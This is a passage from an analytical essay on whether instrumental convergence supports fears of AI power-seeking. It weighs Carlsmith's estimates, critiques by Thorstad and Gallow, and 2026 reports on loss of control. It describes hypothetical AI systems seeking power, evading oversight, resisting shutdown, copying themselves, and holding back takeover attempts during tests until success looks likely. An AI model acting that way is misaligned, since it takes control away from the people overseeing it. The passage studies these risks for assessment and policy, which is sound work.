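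Instrumental convergence mainly supports the third and fourth rows, on the difficulty of building safe systems and the damage unsafe ones do. Carlsmith presents it as an empirical hypothesis. If an advanced system makes plans to pursue objectives its designers didn't intend, we should by default expect it to seek power in some possible circumstances. He allows for exceptions, such as a system that runs an electricity grid and wrongly favours one town during storms but never tries to gain or keep power. He also thinks that whether people seek power depends heavily on their circumstances. Most would cross the street to pick up a billion-dollar cheque, but few would find it worthwhile to try to build a billion-dollar company.

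The hypothesis concerns some possible circumstances, but the two rows concern circumstances that systems will actually encounter. Carlsmith gave the third row only 40 per cent partly because developers can limit what a system can do and what it encounters, and because training against visible power-seeking might be quite effective. Much of his estimate therefore depends on judgements about engineering, though a reader might attribute it to convergence.

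If the claims in these two rows were certain and the rest stayed the same, the total would be about 20 per cent. So on Carlsmith's other figures, even someone convinced that advanced systems will seek power and do enormous damage would expect humanity to probably avoid this catastrophe. Much of the remaining doubt is about whether an attempt to take power would succeed on a global scale. Carlsmith lists obstacles such as the need for computers, money and factories, the difficulty of acting in secret, and the chance that people would respond to earlier, smaller disasters.

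The first two rows are about technology and business. If both were certain, the total would rise to nearly 10 per cent without any change in our view of power-seeking. Carlsmith's 2022 note gives only a new total, so we can't tell which premises he changed his mind about. By 2025 he thought AI agents already planned and pursued results in at least a weak form, which is a reason to raise the probabilities in these rows now.

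Thorstad says the same two premises are the ones that depend on convergence. If he is right that nobody has established a strong enough version of it, the 40 and 65 per cent figures lose some of their support, but not all, because they also rest on what Carlsmith expects of engineers, companies and governments. Halving the 40 per cent figure would halve Carlsmith's overall estimate.

### How likely is likely enough?

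The abstract of Gallow's paper quotes Bostrom's later claim that the "default outcome" of creating a machine superintelligence is existential catastrophe. Gallow does find that agents with randomly chosen desires are biased towards certain kinds of choice. But, as with his weak sense of convergence, a bias can make a choice more likely without making it likely, and an outcome needs a fairly high probability to be called the default.

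Tarsney's remark that a 50 per cent chance of power-seeking would be more than enough to worry about applies to a different decision, whether to release a superintelligent agent. Someone making that decision can have reason to worry without thinking that the agent will probably seek power. Most people wouldn't board an aeroplane with a 5 per cent chance of crashing, and a 5 per cent chance of catastrophe is serious for the same reason. Gallow's point counts against calling catastrophe the default outcome, but not against taking precautions.

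Thorstad replies, in effect, that high stakes don't excuse weak arguments. Governments have held summits and legislatures have debated bills because of existential risk from AI, and he thinks concern on that scale needs an equally strong argument. He has a point, because a small probability justifies a burdensome precaution only if there is some reason to put it at 5 per cent rather than 0.005 per cent, and convergence alone doesn't provide one. Tarsney agrees that more is needed. He lists as a separate premise the difficulty of training an unwanted tendency out of an agent and being sure before release that the training has worked, and he says he doesn't know how hard this will be.

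### Official assessments

Official reports have mostly moved from arguing about all possible goals to measuring particular systems. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) defines loss of control as AI systems operating outside human control with no clear way to regain it. This includes people passively giving up control and systems actively undermining it, though convergence is mainly relevant to active undermining. To assess the risk, the report recommends studying systems' capabilities and their propensities, meaning how often and why they use their ability to undermine control. It also lists warning signs that researchers can test for, such as systems copying themselves without help or resisting shutdown.

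The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), which an international group of experts wrote for policymakers, also discusses loss of control. According to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities Risks and Safeguards*, loss of control might happen if systems become able to evade oversight, carry out long-term plans and resist being shut down, but experts disagree widely about how likely this is. These abilities affect an agent's chance of success, p. Convergence offers a reason why a system might use them, and so a reason to test for them before anything has gone wrong, but it doesn't show how often a system would use them.

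Measuring that is hard. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that current tests don't reliably show what models can do or how they tend to behave, and that models can act differently in use than in training. It calls this an "evidence dilemma" because policymakers who act early may choose harmful or useless measures, while waiting for better evidence could leave society exposed.

The cost condition adds a difficulty that better tests of today's systems wouldn't remove. Suppose an agent will try to seize power only if it sees a chance of success above 60 per cent. It won't try in any test where it sees a 20 or 40 per cent chance, even if it believes the test is real. A forecaster relying on those tests would predict no attempts, and would be wrong once greater abilities or weaker security raised the agent's chances above 60 per cent. The low rates of unauthorised power-seeking in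 some experiments are therefore weak evidence of what the same models would do with a much better chance. Researchers could look for such a threshold by raising the apparent chance of success step by step while keeping the goal and instructions the same.
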